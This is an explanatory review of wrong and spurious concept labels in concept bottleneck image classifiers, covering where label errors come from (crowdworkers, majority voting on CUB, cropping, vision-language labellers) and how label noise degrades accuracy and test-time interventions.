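# Wrong and Spurious Concept Labels in Interpretable Models: Where They Come From and What Deleting Them Does to Predictions

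## How concept-based models use labels, and three ways the labels can be wrong

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, that makes its prediction in two steps. It first scores the input on a fixed list of concepts that people understand, such as "has a hooked beak" or "has gray wings", then computes its answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the architecture its name and modern form. Researchers had built similar systems around 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but neural networks that go straight from pixels to answer were soon more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could have the bottleneck and keep competitive accuracy. They resized one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty that pushes each unit to match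 its concept.

The extra step is there so that people can inspect it. A radiologist can check whether the model scored a knee x-ray as showing a bone spur, change that score, and see how the predicted severity changes. But the penalty requires a person or another model to label which concepts are present in every training image. Only these labels tie a unit in the network to the words "bone spur".

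### From a photograph to a species

The first part of a concept-based model, the concept predictor, is a deep neural network that turns an image's pixels into one score per concept, where 1 means certainly present. For a photograph of a Heermann's gull, a gray seabird with a black tail and an orange beak, it might score "gray body" at 0.9, "black tail" at 0.8 and "orange beak" at 0.9. The second part, the task predictor, is usually a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the products. The model predicts the species with the highest total.

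If Heermann's gull has the made-up weights 2, 1 and 3, its total is 1.8 + 0.8 + 2.7 = 5.3. A yellow-beaked gull with weights 3, 1 and −3 gets 2.7 + 0.8 − 2.7 = 0.8, so the model predicts "Heermann's gull". The products also serve as the explanation, because they show that the orange beak counted most.

In symbols, each training example is a triple (x, c, y): an image x, a list c of k concept labels (1 for present, 0 for absent), and a task label y, here the species. The concept predictor g maps x to k scores, and the task predictor f maps those scores to a prediction, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Training uses two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the scores g(x) lie from the labels c, added up over the concepts. The task loss L_Y measures how far the final prediction lies from y. (The letters are not standard everywhere, and some papers swap f and g.)

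A model's concept accuracy and task accuracy can differ. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a face classifier that wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to tell men from women. The classifier's answer may well be right, but its explanation is still false. High concept accuracy can also mislead, because researchers measure it on held-out examples whose labels usually come from the same source as the training labels. A concept predictor that reproduces a systematic labelling mistake is then scored as correct. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can similarly show high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

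### The datasets

Experiments on faulty concepts keep returning to the same few collections of images.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers labeled each photograph for 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues cut these to 112 and gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having black wings. AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with 40 attributes such as eyeglasses or smiling. It has no predefined task, so researchers use some of the attributes as task labels and the others as concepts.

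The remaining two datasets are medical. The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) supplies 36,369 knee x-rays that radiologists graded for signs such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Ten of these signs serve as concepts, and the task is to predict overall arthritis severity on a four-level scale. Derm7pt contains images of skin lesions, and its concepts are the criteria of a seven-point checklist doctors use to look for melanoma.

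CUB and OAI assign concept labels differently, which affects how to repair them. Two knees with the same severity can have different concept labels in OAI, but in Koh and colleagues' processed version of CUB, all photographs of a species share the same 112 concept labels. One wrong majority vote therefore puts a wrong label on every training photograph of that species.

### Three ways to train, and where a bad label goes

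Koh and colleagues describe three ways of fitting the two parts.

*Independent* training fits g and f separately. The concept predictor minimises L_C(g(x), c), and the task predictor minimises L_Y(f(c), y), which means that f learns from the human labels and first meets the output of g at test time. *Sequential* training fits g in the same way, then fits f on the scores that g actually produces, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

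L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c),

where the number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. On CUB, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test birds and the joint model about 20%, against 17.5% for a standard network.

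Under independent training, a wrong concept label in the training data does harm twice, because g learns to reproduce it and f learns its weights from it. If a third of the Heermann's gulls are labelled "no orange beak", f will give too little weight to orange beaks, however well g recognises them. Under sequential training, g is just as wrong, but f can adapt by giving less weight to concepts that g predicts badly. Joint training also changes g. When a concept label makes the species harder to predict, the task loss can outweigh the concept loss, and the concept's score drifts towards whatever helps predict the species. Researchers use "leakage" for information in a concept's score that helps with the task but isn't part of what the concept means.

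Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* by corrupting a set share of the CUB training labels at random and training a model in each of the three ways. They also found that wrong concept labels alone did nearly as much damage as wrong concept and species labels together. Each cell gives the percentage of species the model got right, then the percentage of concepts.

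| Labels corrupted | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7 / 93.8 | 66.6 / 93.8 | 75.2 / 85.9 |
| 20% | 50.3 / 91.6 | 59.3 / 91.6 | 69.2 / 78.4 |
| 30% | 23.3 / 89.1 | 47.0 / 89.1 | 59.8 / 67.6 |
| 40% | 4.0 / 85.4 | 6.1 / 85.4 | 50.1 / 57.3 |

With 40% of the labels corrupted, the joint model still identifies the species of half of the birds correctly, while the accuracy of the other two models has collapsed. But its concept scores are right only 57% of the time, on yes-or-no questions where random guessing would score 50%. Its explanations are therefore close to worthless, and one can't tell this from its species accuracy.

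The high concept figures for the other two models also deserve some suspicion, because most concept labels in CUB are "absent". Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent at about one to nine, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would look accurate but be useless for telling birds apart.

### Correcting a prediction by hand

If a shadow falls across the gull's beak, the concept predictor might score "orange beak" at 0.1. Heermann's gull would then drop to 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.9, the yellow-beaked gull would rise to 2.7 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 3.2, and the model would give the wrong species. If a birdwatcher who can see the beak replaces 0.1 with 1, the totals become 5.6 for Heermann's gull and 0.5 for the yellow-beaked gull, and the answer is right again. In an intervention like this one, someone overwrites a predicted concept value at test time, and f recomputes the answer.

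Interventions can greatly reduce error, but the gain depends on how the model was trained. On the OAI x-rays, where severity runs from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 by supplying the true values of just two concepts. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its task predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when given the true values. Its scores had drifted away from the concepts they were named after, so its task predictor had not learned to use the true value of "bone spur".

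An intervention cannot repair the model. It changes one number for one image and leaves every parameter of g and f unchanged, so the next gull with a shadow across its beak gets the same 0.1. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) and *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) both start from this limitation and present lasting repairs. Hu, Ren and colleagues use influence functions to estimate the effect of changed training data instead of training the model again.

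A second reason is that bad labels damage the weights of f during training, and correcting the concept scores does not repair those weights. Park and colleagues found that correcting every concept at test time raised species accuracy to 99.8% in a CUB model trained on clean labels. In a model trained with 40% of the labels corrupted, the same correction reached only 53.1%, well below the clean model's 74.3% without corrections. After correction, every input to f was right, so the remaining errors must come from its weights.

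### Three faults

The concept labels form a table, with one row per training image and one column per concept. A label can be wrong in three ways.

The simplest is a **concept-label error**, a single wrong label for a concept that is otherwise labelled correctly. For example, a crowdworker looks at a bird with a rufous (reddish-brown) belly and ticks "red belly". The concept itself is valid, and other people label it correctly on other photographs. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention subjective judgement and tired annotators as ordinary causes in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*.

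A **wrongly attributed concept** is a label column that systematically tracks something other than the concept it is named after, or that marks the concept as present in images that don't show it. The OAI data contain a plausible case. Radiologists graded joint space for all participants, but they graded the other signs only for people who had reached a threshold level of arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers who prepared the data filled in zeros. A zero under "sclerosis" (hardened bone) can therefore mean that a radiologist looked and found none, or that nobody looked. Eight of the ten concepts have this problem, so their columns partly record whether the person ever had arthritis, which is nearly what the model is supposed to predict. The number of false zeros is unknown but may be small, since people without arthritis mostly lack these signs.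 Koh and colleagues state their assumption that ungraded signs were absent. They also merged the two lowest severity grades because most of those knees could not be distinguished by their concept labels.

A concept's name can also fail to match what the model learned even when the labels are correct. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input image and reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. This is a fault in g, and relabelling may not fix it.

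A **spurious concept** is one whose column should not be in the table, even if every cell is correct, because it is related to the task only through a coincidence or bias in the data. Enouen and Galhotra give the example of "beach" or "grass" in a bird classifier. The "beach" label can be correct, and seabirds do appear on beaches more often than warblers do, but a model that relies on the beach will fail on a gull photographed in a field.

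An experiment by Koh and colleagues shows how much the choice of concepts matters. They pasted each CUB species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. A standard network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the CBMs misclassified only 48 to 50%. The concepts described birds, not places, and each concept occurred in many species, so it appeared on many backgrounds. Adding a "beach" concept would presumably remove much of this protection.

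Whether a concept is spurious depends on the task and on where the model will be used, so someone who knows the field has to decide. A concept can be useful without being causal. Koh and colleagues imagine a knee model that uses swelling, which goes along with arthritis without causing it. Swelling is a good concept as long as that link holds wherever the model will be used. Enouen and Galhotra allow for an expert who deliberately keeps a "spurious" concept, knowing that it will work in practice.

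The literature on deleting concepts doesn't draw these distinctions clearly. Hu and colleagues give "incorrect attribution or spurious concepts" as the reasons for removing a concept from all the training data, but don't define either term in the main text of their paper. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) extend the method in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* and repeat the phrase. They also mention concepts that people come to regard as discriminatory. This is a separate problem, because such a concept can be accurately labelled and reliably predictive even if nobody should use it.

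The looseness matters because the faults need different repairs. A wrong cell should be corrected and the model updated to match. Deleting the whole "red belly" column over a few slips would throw away thousands of good labels. A wrongly attributed column needs new labels or an accurate name, or deletion if neither is possible. A less drastic option for the OAI zeros is to treat them as missing and compute the concept loss only on knees that a radiologist graded. Relabelling doesn't help with a spurious column, because the labels are already right. The column has to be deleted, and Enouen and Galhotra warn that even then the remaining concepts may still carry its signal.

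## Where wrong concept labels come from

Wrong labels can enter a concept dataset when people annotate the images, when researchers clean up those annotations, when training software crops the images, and when a model replaces human annotators. The source of an error largely determines whether new labels would help repair the concept. Researchers have measured error rates for some of these steps, but for others they have only described how errors could arise.

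### What people see and tick

A professional labelling company supplied the labels for CelebA's 40 face attributes, and the dataset's creators did not describe the company's methods or accuracy. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) first had two people independently label 1,000 of the images to see how good such labels could be at best. The two disagreed about eyeglasses in only three images, all of people with glasses pushed up on their heads. But they disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 images, pointy noses in 490 and oval faces in 466, about as often as if both had tossed coins. They reached 95% agreement on only 12 of the 40 attributes.

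For those 12, Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's own labels. They drew at least 500 images with each original value, and two people agreed on the correct answer for each. Some of the error rates:

| Attribute | Wrong among "present" labels | Wrong among "absent" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Gray hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |
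| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |

These rates are surprisingly high for concepts that people can label consistently. Wu and colleagues suspect loose definitions, such as how much stubble counts as a beard, but this is a guess because they don't know what instructions the company's labellers had.

The error rates also differ between "present" and "absent" labels, which overall accuracy doesn't show. About 3% of the images in another part of the audit are labeled "bald". At that frequency, the two error rates for "bald" combine to an overall error rate of about 1.7%. The labels would be more than 98% accurate overall even though over two in five "bald" labels are wrong, and the concept predictor has to learn what baldness looks like from those few positive examples. Precision (the share of "present" labels that are right) and recall (the share of truly present concepts that are labeled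 "present") are more informative. A separate manual check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) put CelebA at 85% accuracy, 83% precision and 89% recall over all attributes, with a warning to treat the figures as indicators only.

CelebA also contains many photographs twice, with small edits, so the two copies should have identical labels. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 such pairs. The "pointy nose" labels conflicted in 860 of them, 42% of the number expected from random labelling at the same frequency. The two new annotators agreed on "high cheekbones" no better than chance, yet the original labels conflicted in only 343 pairs, 14% of the number expected by chance. Perhaps the company's labellers applied a fairly consistent criterion that other people don't infer from the words "high cheekbones". If so, the column is a wrongly attributed concept, because it tracks a feature that its name doesn't identify.

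The CUB labels have a different weakness. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, labelled each photograph. The worker also rated their certainty as "not visible", "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but gave only one rating for a whole group of options, such as all the beak shapes. Someone who chose "probably" may have been sure that the beak was not rounded and unsure only whether it was dagger-like or pointed, and the rating doesn't show this.

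In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to spread probabilities over the options in all 28 groups for two CUB photographs each. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, partly because they correctly gave zero to rare colours such as purple, but a few people did very badly. As a group, they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and they rarely chose "buff" even when it fitted. These results probably exaggerate ordinary error, because concept-based models had misclassified about half of the photographs. The answer key was also imperfect, since it came from averaging the original CUB labels over each species.

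Medical concept labels also depend on how researchers encode uncertain annotations. CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, has labels for 14 findings, each marked positive, negative or uncertain. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) turns "uncertain" into "absent", while Collins and colleagues encode it as 0.5. The same x-ray can therefore have different concept labels in training. Collins and colleagues add that "uncertain" may reflect a person's doubt or a problem in extracting the annotation. Penaloza and colleagues describe healthcare data as noisy and subjectively labelled, but do not report how often clinicians disagree.

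Human labeling errors are concentrated in certain concepts and mostly go in one direction. Park and colleagues list mistakes, disagreement and uneven expertise as causes, but they corrupted every concept at the same rate and in both directions. Their experiments show how sensitive a model is to wrong labels in general, but don't reproduce a column like "goatee", where most of the positive labels are wrong and nearly all of the negative ones are right.

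### One vote per species

Koh and colleagues took their majority vote to reduce the noise in the CUB labels, and many later papers use the result.

Suppose annotators tick "black wings" on 33 of a species' 60 photographs. That is 55%, so all 60 photographs get the label, including 27 whose annotators did not give it. Whether this is a repair depends on the birds:

- If every bird of the species has black wings, and 27 annotators misjudged the light or clicked carelessly, the vote has corrected 27 errors.
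- If the males have black wings and the females brown ones, and the annotators were right every time, the vote has created 27 errors.
- If every bird has black wings but a branch hides them in 27 photographs, the new label is true of the bird and false of the picture. The concept predictor must then learn "black wings" partly from images without visible wings.

Majority voting works very well when birds of a species look alike and annotators err independently. If each of 60 annotators has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than one time in a million. Voting works badly when annotators split between two names for the same feature. If 26 of the 60 call a belly red and 28 call it rufous, neither name gets a majority, so the whole species is labelled with neither. Yet Koh and colleagues gave confusion between "red" and "rufous" as their example of the noise that voting was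 meant to remove.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the voted labels with the original ones. They agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, which leaves about 20 conflicts per photograph across the 112 concepts. In 64 to 65% of the conflicts, the annotator marked the concept as present and the vote changed it to absent.

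The voted label is not wrong in every conflict. Some workers ticked body and tail concepts for a photograph that shows only the bird's head, and the vote may well be more reliable there. But annotators' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels marked "definitely", about 55% of the total, agreement rose only to 84%. They attribute most of the mismatch to hidden body parts and to real variation within species, such as differences between the sexes.

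The voted labels also change what high concept accuracy means. A concept predictor that matched every annotator would score only 82% against the voted labels, yet ordinary CBMs score about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such models must be recognising the species and reproducing its list of concepts. This isn't conclusive, because a good model could also be right where the annotators were wrong, but a second experiment supports their conclusion.

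They built a model in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see which patch produced the score. When they trained it on the voted labels, the deciding patch was near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was predicting many body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is a good clue to the species. When they trained it on the per-image labels instead, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, though tails and legs stayed below 10%. Besides adding noise, voting had given every bird with a certain kind of head the same label for "black tail", so the concept predictor could learn the head and ignore the tail.

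Majority voting mislabels birds that look unusual for their species. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a minority have white ones, and the vote labels them all black. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that a model trained on these labels tends to identify a tern with white underparts correctly only if it wrongly scores them as black. A birdwatcher who corrects that score can therefore make a correct prediction wrong. Researchers still use voting because it greatly reduces the error in predicting the species, as the same experiments show.

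### Concepts cropped out of the picture

Even a correct label can become wrong during training. Image models usually train on randomly cropped, flipped or blurred copies of each photograph, so that they don't memorise the originals. The concept labels stay the same, so if a crop removes a gull's tail, the copy is still labelled "black tail: present". Penaloza and colleagues argue that this makes some mislabelling inevitable in concept bottleneck models, however careful the annotators were.

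The paper doesn't report how often cropping removes a labeled feature, but simple geometry shows that the rate can be high. Suppose each crop keeps 80% of a photograph's width, starting at a random position, and the tail lies in the rightmost tenth. Crops that start in the left half of the possible range miss the tail entirely, so half of the training copies show no tail. Cropping can only make "present" labels wrong, because it can't add a feature that the photograph lacks.

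Wu and colleagues judged CelebA's labels from images cropped to the face and found that 55.8% of the "wearing necklace" labels were wrong, along with 30% for neckties and 17% for earrings. The figure for hats, which are harder to crop away, was 5.8%. The researchers suspect that the original labellers saw the full photographs. If so, many of these people were wearing necklaces, and cropping the images made the labels wrong.

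Changing the label to "absent" would also be wrong, because a tern whose wings are out of sight may still have black wings, and a linear task predictor treats a zero as evidence against species that have them. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this on CUB images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Setting the hidden concepts to zero raised the species error to more than seven times its starting level. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with images of people holding microphones in front of their mouths, and added a third value, "information not visible", for 797 images. CUB records the locations of 15 body parts in each photograph, so a training program could in principle check whether a crop still contains the tail and skip the tail labels if it doesn't.

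### Labels from vision-language models

Labelling a hundred concepts in every image is expensive, so many newer CBMs get their labels from a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text. In 2025, Debole and colleagues compared labels from three VLMs with existing labels. CLIP represents images and phrases as lists of numbers, so that a phrase's list is close to those of the images it describes. Grounding DINO looks for the object named in a phrase and draws a box around it. They asked LLaVA, a chat model, a yes-or-no question about each concept. Besides CUB and CelebA, they used Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes that each show one coloured object in a room. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

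| Model | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53 / 58 | 58 / 65 | 32 / 30 |
| Grounding DINO | 97 / 90 | 56 / 54 | 18 / 64 |
| LLaVA | 92 / 66 | 69 / 67 | 13 / 13 |

The ranking of the datasets is surprising, because fine details of plumage should be harder to label than a red ball in front of a green wall. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn scenes are too unlike the photographs the VLMs were trained on. The concept names may also cause some of the errors. The Shapes3D list has separate concepts for "azure" and "blue", and its eight sizes include "slightly big" and "enormous", which nobody could apply reliably without first seeing the whole range.

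The high scores on CUB also need qualification. The question to LLaVA named the bird's species first, so if the reference labels were the voted ones, as is usual with these 112 concepts, LLaVA could answer correctly from general knowledge of the species without examining the photograph. Debole and colleagues also recorded "absent" whenever they could not get a clear yes or no, which may have lowered LLaVA's recall. The CLIP figures come from a classifier they trained for each concept on CLIP's image representations, so these figures don't show how well CLIP labels images unaided.

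Grounding DINO's advantage may have a similar explanation. VLG-CBM, the type of CBM that uses this detector, normally has it look only for the concepts listed for the image's own class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced every concept name with a nonsense phrase such as "bird pizza" but kept the lists that tied names to species. The detector still found "bird pizza" in some photographs, and since it looked for each phrase only in photographs of the species on whose lists the phrase appeared, a positive label revealed information about the species. The resulting CBM could identify birds correctly from one or two meaningless concepts. Labels made this way can be wrongly attributed even when their names are sensible, because they partly record which concepts the detector was told to look for in each image.

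The same paper compared a multimodal language model's labels with CUB's original per-image annotations, for 293 concepts and 25 photographs each. Given only the concept's name and a grid of all 25 photographs, the model was right 65.9% of the time. Showing it 25 examples of the concept first raised this to 69.5%, and showing the test photographs one at a time raised it to 74.0%. The last step takes 25 times as many calls to the model, which would raise the estimated cost for ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs, from $370 to $9,250.

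These scores look poor next to Debole and colleagues' figures, but they were measured against different and much noisier annotations. The voted species labels match the same kind of annotation only 82% of the time, so a stronger VLM might score little higher on this test even if it labelled every bird correctly. Reassuringly, when the experimenters replaced 5 of the 25 example images with images of a different concept, the labelling model wrongly labelled 23.2% of the test images showing that other concept as positive, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

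Labels can also be wrong because the labeller never checked for the concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a list of 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, but its detector, OWLv2, looks only for those assigned to an image's class. All the others are marked absent. A photograph of a dog on a sofa may get the label "sofa: absent" because the detector never looked for a sofa, much like the ungraded knees in the OAI data. Leaving the unchecked concepts out of the concept loss changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.47 percentage points, so task accuracy would hardly have revealed the false "absent" labels.

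That paper also compared two labellers on 236 phrases about relations between things, each true of its image. GPT-4o detected 89.4% of them and OWLv2 detected 99.6%. These results show that both models miss few true relations, but not how often they report false ones, since a labeller that always answered "present" would score 100%.

VLM labelling has kept improving in 2026, but its users still add correction steps. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, call VLM labels "not entirely reliable" and combine them with a small number of expert labels. *VIGOR* (2026), which tests whether multimodal models give correct visual reasons for their answers, uses GPT-5.4 to inspect each image and add visible concepts that the source labels missed. This step raises recall, but because it can only add labels, its mistakes become false "present" labels.

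### Concepts written by language models

Researchers often have no list of concepts, so they ask a language model which features would help to recognise each class. Its answers are based on what people have written about the class, and much of that isn't visible in a photograph. Debole and colleagues collected examples for CUB from three published CBMs, all of which used lists that had already been filtered. The examples include "loud, rasping voice", "a loud caw", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond. Another is being named after the painter Grandma Moses. This was presumably meant for Anna's hummingbird, which is actually named after a French duchess.

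In the next step, a VLM scores each concept on every image, and it returns a number even when the concept is unusable. For "a loud caw", CLIP will probably give images of crows a high score, because texts about crows mention cawing. The column labeled "a loud caw" then works as a crow detector. This may improve the model's accuracy, but a user who reads the explanation will think the model has evidence of a sound, which an image can't provide.

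Irrelevant concepts can affect predictions. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* shows the explanation that a variant of VLG-CBM gave for a photograph of a great grey shrike. The third most important reason was the absence of a "large black spider". The label is surely correct, since the photograph shows no such spider, but it is hard to see why that should favour a shrike over the other 199 bird species, so the concept should be removed.

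It is less clear how common such concepts are. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the top concepts of several methods on CUB photographs. It reports that when a method uses an externally proposed concept list, its top concepts include visible features, but also features that don't match the bird or that nobody could check by eye. But the evidence is a selection of examples, which the researchers tagged by hand to compare rival methods with their own.

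Filtering has become more elaborate. *VIGOR* had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judge every candidate concept, and kept those that at least two accepted. GPT-5.4 then removed duplicates and variant wordings, leaving 3,011 concepts. Like the vote among crowdworkers, this vote removes mistakes that only one voter makes but can miss mistakes that voters share. Three models trained on similar text may all accept the same bad concept.

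### Biased samples

The choice of photographs can make a concept such as "beach" spurious. Suppose a correctly labelled collection has 100 seabirds, 95 of them on beaches, and 100 warblers, 5 of them on beaches. In this collection a bird on a beach is a seabird 95% of the time, so the task predictor gives "beach" a large weight in favour of seabirds. Then someone uses the model at a coastal reserve where half of the seabirds and half of the warblers are on the beach. There the concept doesn't help distinguish seabirds from warblers, but the predictor still gives it the same weight.

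The fault lies in how the photographers or collectors chose their subjects, so an audit like the one of CelebA would find no errors in this column. More photographs from the same source would not help, because they would repeat the same proportions. Someone can detect the fault only by comparing the collection with the place where the model will be used.

Biased samples can also damage concepts that do belong in the table. Debole and colleagues give the example of baldness and beards, which are likely to occur together in a collection of faces. A concept predictor trained on those faces can score "beard" partly from the lack of hair on the head. A clean-shaven bald man then gets a high score for "beard", although the training labels for both concepts may have been correct. Deleting "bald" from the table wouldn't necessarily help, since the bare scalp is still in the image and still predicts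 the "beard" labels. Adding photographs that break the pattern, such as bald men without beards, would address the cause.

### Changed knowledge and changed norms

Some concepts are acceptable when a model is built but become faulty later, even though the images and labels stay the same. Lin and colleagues describe two causes. New medical research can change the list of known risk factors, leaving a lung cancer model without a concept it needs or reliant on one that doctors no longer accept. Norms can also change, as when people reject the use of demographic factors in models that predict the course of a pandemic. Lin and colleagues also mention poisoned training data, where someone who can edit a dataset corrupts its labels on purpose.

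The evidence that a concept's removal worked depends on whether new knowledge or new norms prompted it. If researchers find that a risk factor never affected the disease, its link with the diagnosis came from biased data or chance, and the concept was spurious. Removing it should make the model more reliable on new patients. But removing a demographic factor because norms have changed can make predictions less accurate if the factor still predicts the outcome, so a drop in accuracy doesn't mean the removal failed.

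Both kinds of objection can apply to the same column. CelebA includes the attribute "attractive", and Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about it on 377 of 1,000 images. Clearer instructions might reduce the disagreement, but they would not settle whether a model should score people's looks at all.

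## How much damage wrong concept labels do

Nobody has a fully correct set of concept labels for a large image collection, so researchers can't directly measure the damage done by natural mistakes. Instead, they take labels they are willing to treat as correct, flip a known share, train a model, and measure how much worse it performs. Two 2025 studies that did this seem to disagree. Park and colleagues flipped one concept label in ten, and their bird classifier lost 16.6 percentage points of species accuracy. Penaloza and colleagues flipped at least that share, and their standard model lost 2 points. The results differ mostly because of how the two teams trained their models, and the smaller loss is less reassuring than it looks.

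### Flipping labels at random

Park and colleagues flipped each concept label independently with probability γ. At γ = 0.1 the average CUB photograph gets about 11 wrong labels out of 112, and at γ = 0.4 it gets about 45. Their main experiments used independent training, so both the concept predictor g and the linear task predictor f learned from the flipped labels. The table gives the percentage of images whose species or animal was identified correctly, along with a concept alignment score out of 100, which is high when images that lie close together in the model's internal representation share the same true concepts.

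| Labels flipped | CUB accuracy | CUB alignment | AwA2 accuracy | AwA2 alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 71.8 | 82.3 | 75.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 58.4 | 41.9 | 68.5 |

Wrong labels do much less damage on AwA2 than on CUB, probably because AwA2 has about 750 photographs of each animal, while CUB has about 60 of each bird species. Random mistakes cancel out better over 750 examples. AwA2 also has only 50 animals to tell apart, so a model can get more concepts wrong and still identify the animal.

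The CUB result also holds for other networks. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 0.9% for a smaller convolutional network (ResNet-18) and from 73.7% to 1.7% for a vision transformer. Four newer kinds of CBM also lost task and concept accuracy.

Wrong species labels alone did far less damage than wrong concept labels. Park and colleagues attribute this to f being a single linear layer, which has little capacity to memorise wrong species labels. A two-layer f did slightly worse at every noise level, which fits their explanation.

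Two features of the experiment also favour this result. First, independent training doesn't use the species labels to train g, so corrupting them can't harm it. Second, noise at the same rate is more confusing in the concept labels than in the species labels. When 40% of a yes-or-no concept's labels flip, the right answer leads by only 60 to 40. When 40% of the species labels change to another species at random, the right species still has 60% of the labels, and each of the 199 wrong ones gets about 0.2%. So the comparison doesn't show that species labels matter less in general, and a joint model might be more sensitive to errors in them because its g does learn from them.

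### Why rare concepts suffer most

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 photographs show an orange beak, a prevalence of 5%. If 10% of the labels flip, 45 of those 50 photographs keep their "present" label, and 95 of the other 950 gain a false one. Now 140 photographs (14%) have the label "present", but only 45 of them, about a third, show an orange beak. If 40% of the labels flip, 30 "present" labels are true and 380 are false, so only about 7% are right.

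For a concept that appears in half of the photographs, flipping 10% of the labels leaves 90% of the "present" labels correct, and flipping 40% leaves 60% correct. The same flip rate does far more damage to the "present" labels of a rare concept.

In general, if a share p of the images truly shows a concept, the share with the label "present" after flipping is

p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)γ = γ + (1 − 2γ)p.

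At γ = 0.4 this is 0.4 + 0.2p, which lies between 40% and 60% for any p, so rare and common concepts get almost the same number of "present" labels. Park and colleagues saw this in their data, where at 40% noise most concepts had roughly 2,000 "present" labels.

With enough photographs, g could still learn the concept, because a photograph with an orange beak has a 60% chance of a "present" label, against 40% for one without. CUB is too small for that. A concept with 5% prevalence appears in about 300 of its 5,994 training photographs. When 40% of labels are flipped, about 180 of those photographs keep their "present" label, and g has to learn what they have in common while about 2,280 others carry the same label wrongly. Park and colleagues gave "present" labels extra weight in training to make up for their rarity, but this also gave extra weight to the false ones.

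The damage was uneven. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average over all 112 concepts, and about 23% were. Some concepts will nearly always fall by more than the average, but the gap between the two groups was large. With 20% of the labels flipped, g was right 66.5% of the time on susceptible concepts and 99.0% on the rest. With 40% flipped, the figures were 39.6% and 98.6%. A similar set of concepts was susceptible when the flipping was repeated with different random seeds, so chance doesn't explain the unevenness.

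Rarity seems a better explanation than the one Park and colleagues suggest, which is that these concepts are more ambiguous in meaning. An accuracy of 39.6% on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing, so g must be repeating the same mistake. Park and colleagues looked for susceptible concepts species by species, starting with Le Conte's sparrow. If heavy noise makes g score nearly everything as absent, g will be right about almost every concept the sparrow lacks and wrong about most of those it has. That would produce this pattern, though nobody has checked it directly.

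Damage to the susceptible concepts could also explain why species accuracy falls so much. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in f all belonged to the susceptible group. When 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped, correcting just the most susceptible concept in each test photograph raised species accuracy by around 10 points, and correcting fewer than five often raised it to the level of the clean model. This is good evidence that a few concepts account for most of the loss, but not quite proof, because correcting heavily weighted concepts would help an undamaged model too.

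### Damage to the scores and damage to the weights

When someone corrects every concept at test time, any remaining errors come from the weights of f. Accuracy after full correction was 99.8% with clean training labels. It fell to 98.4% with 10% of the labels flipped, then to 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1% as the flipped share rose to 40%.

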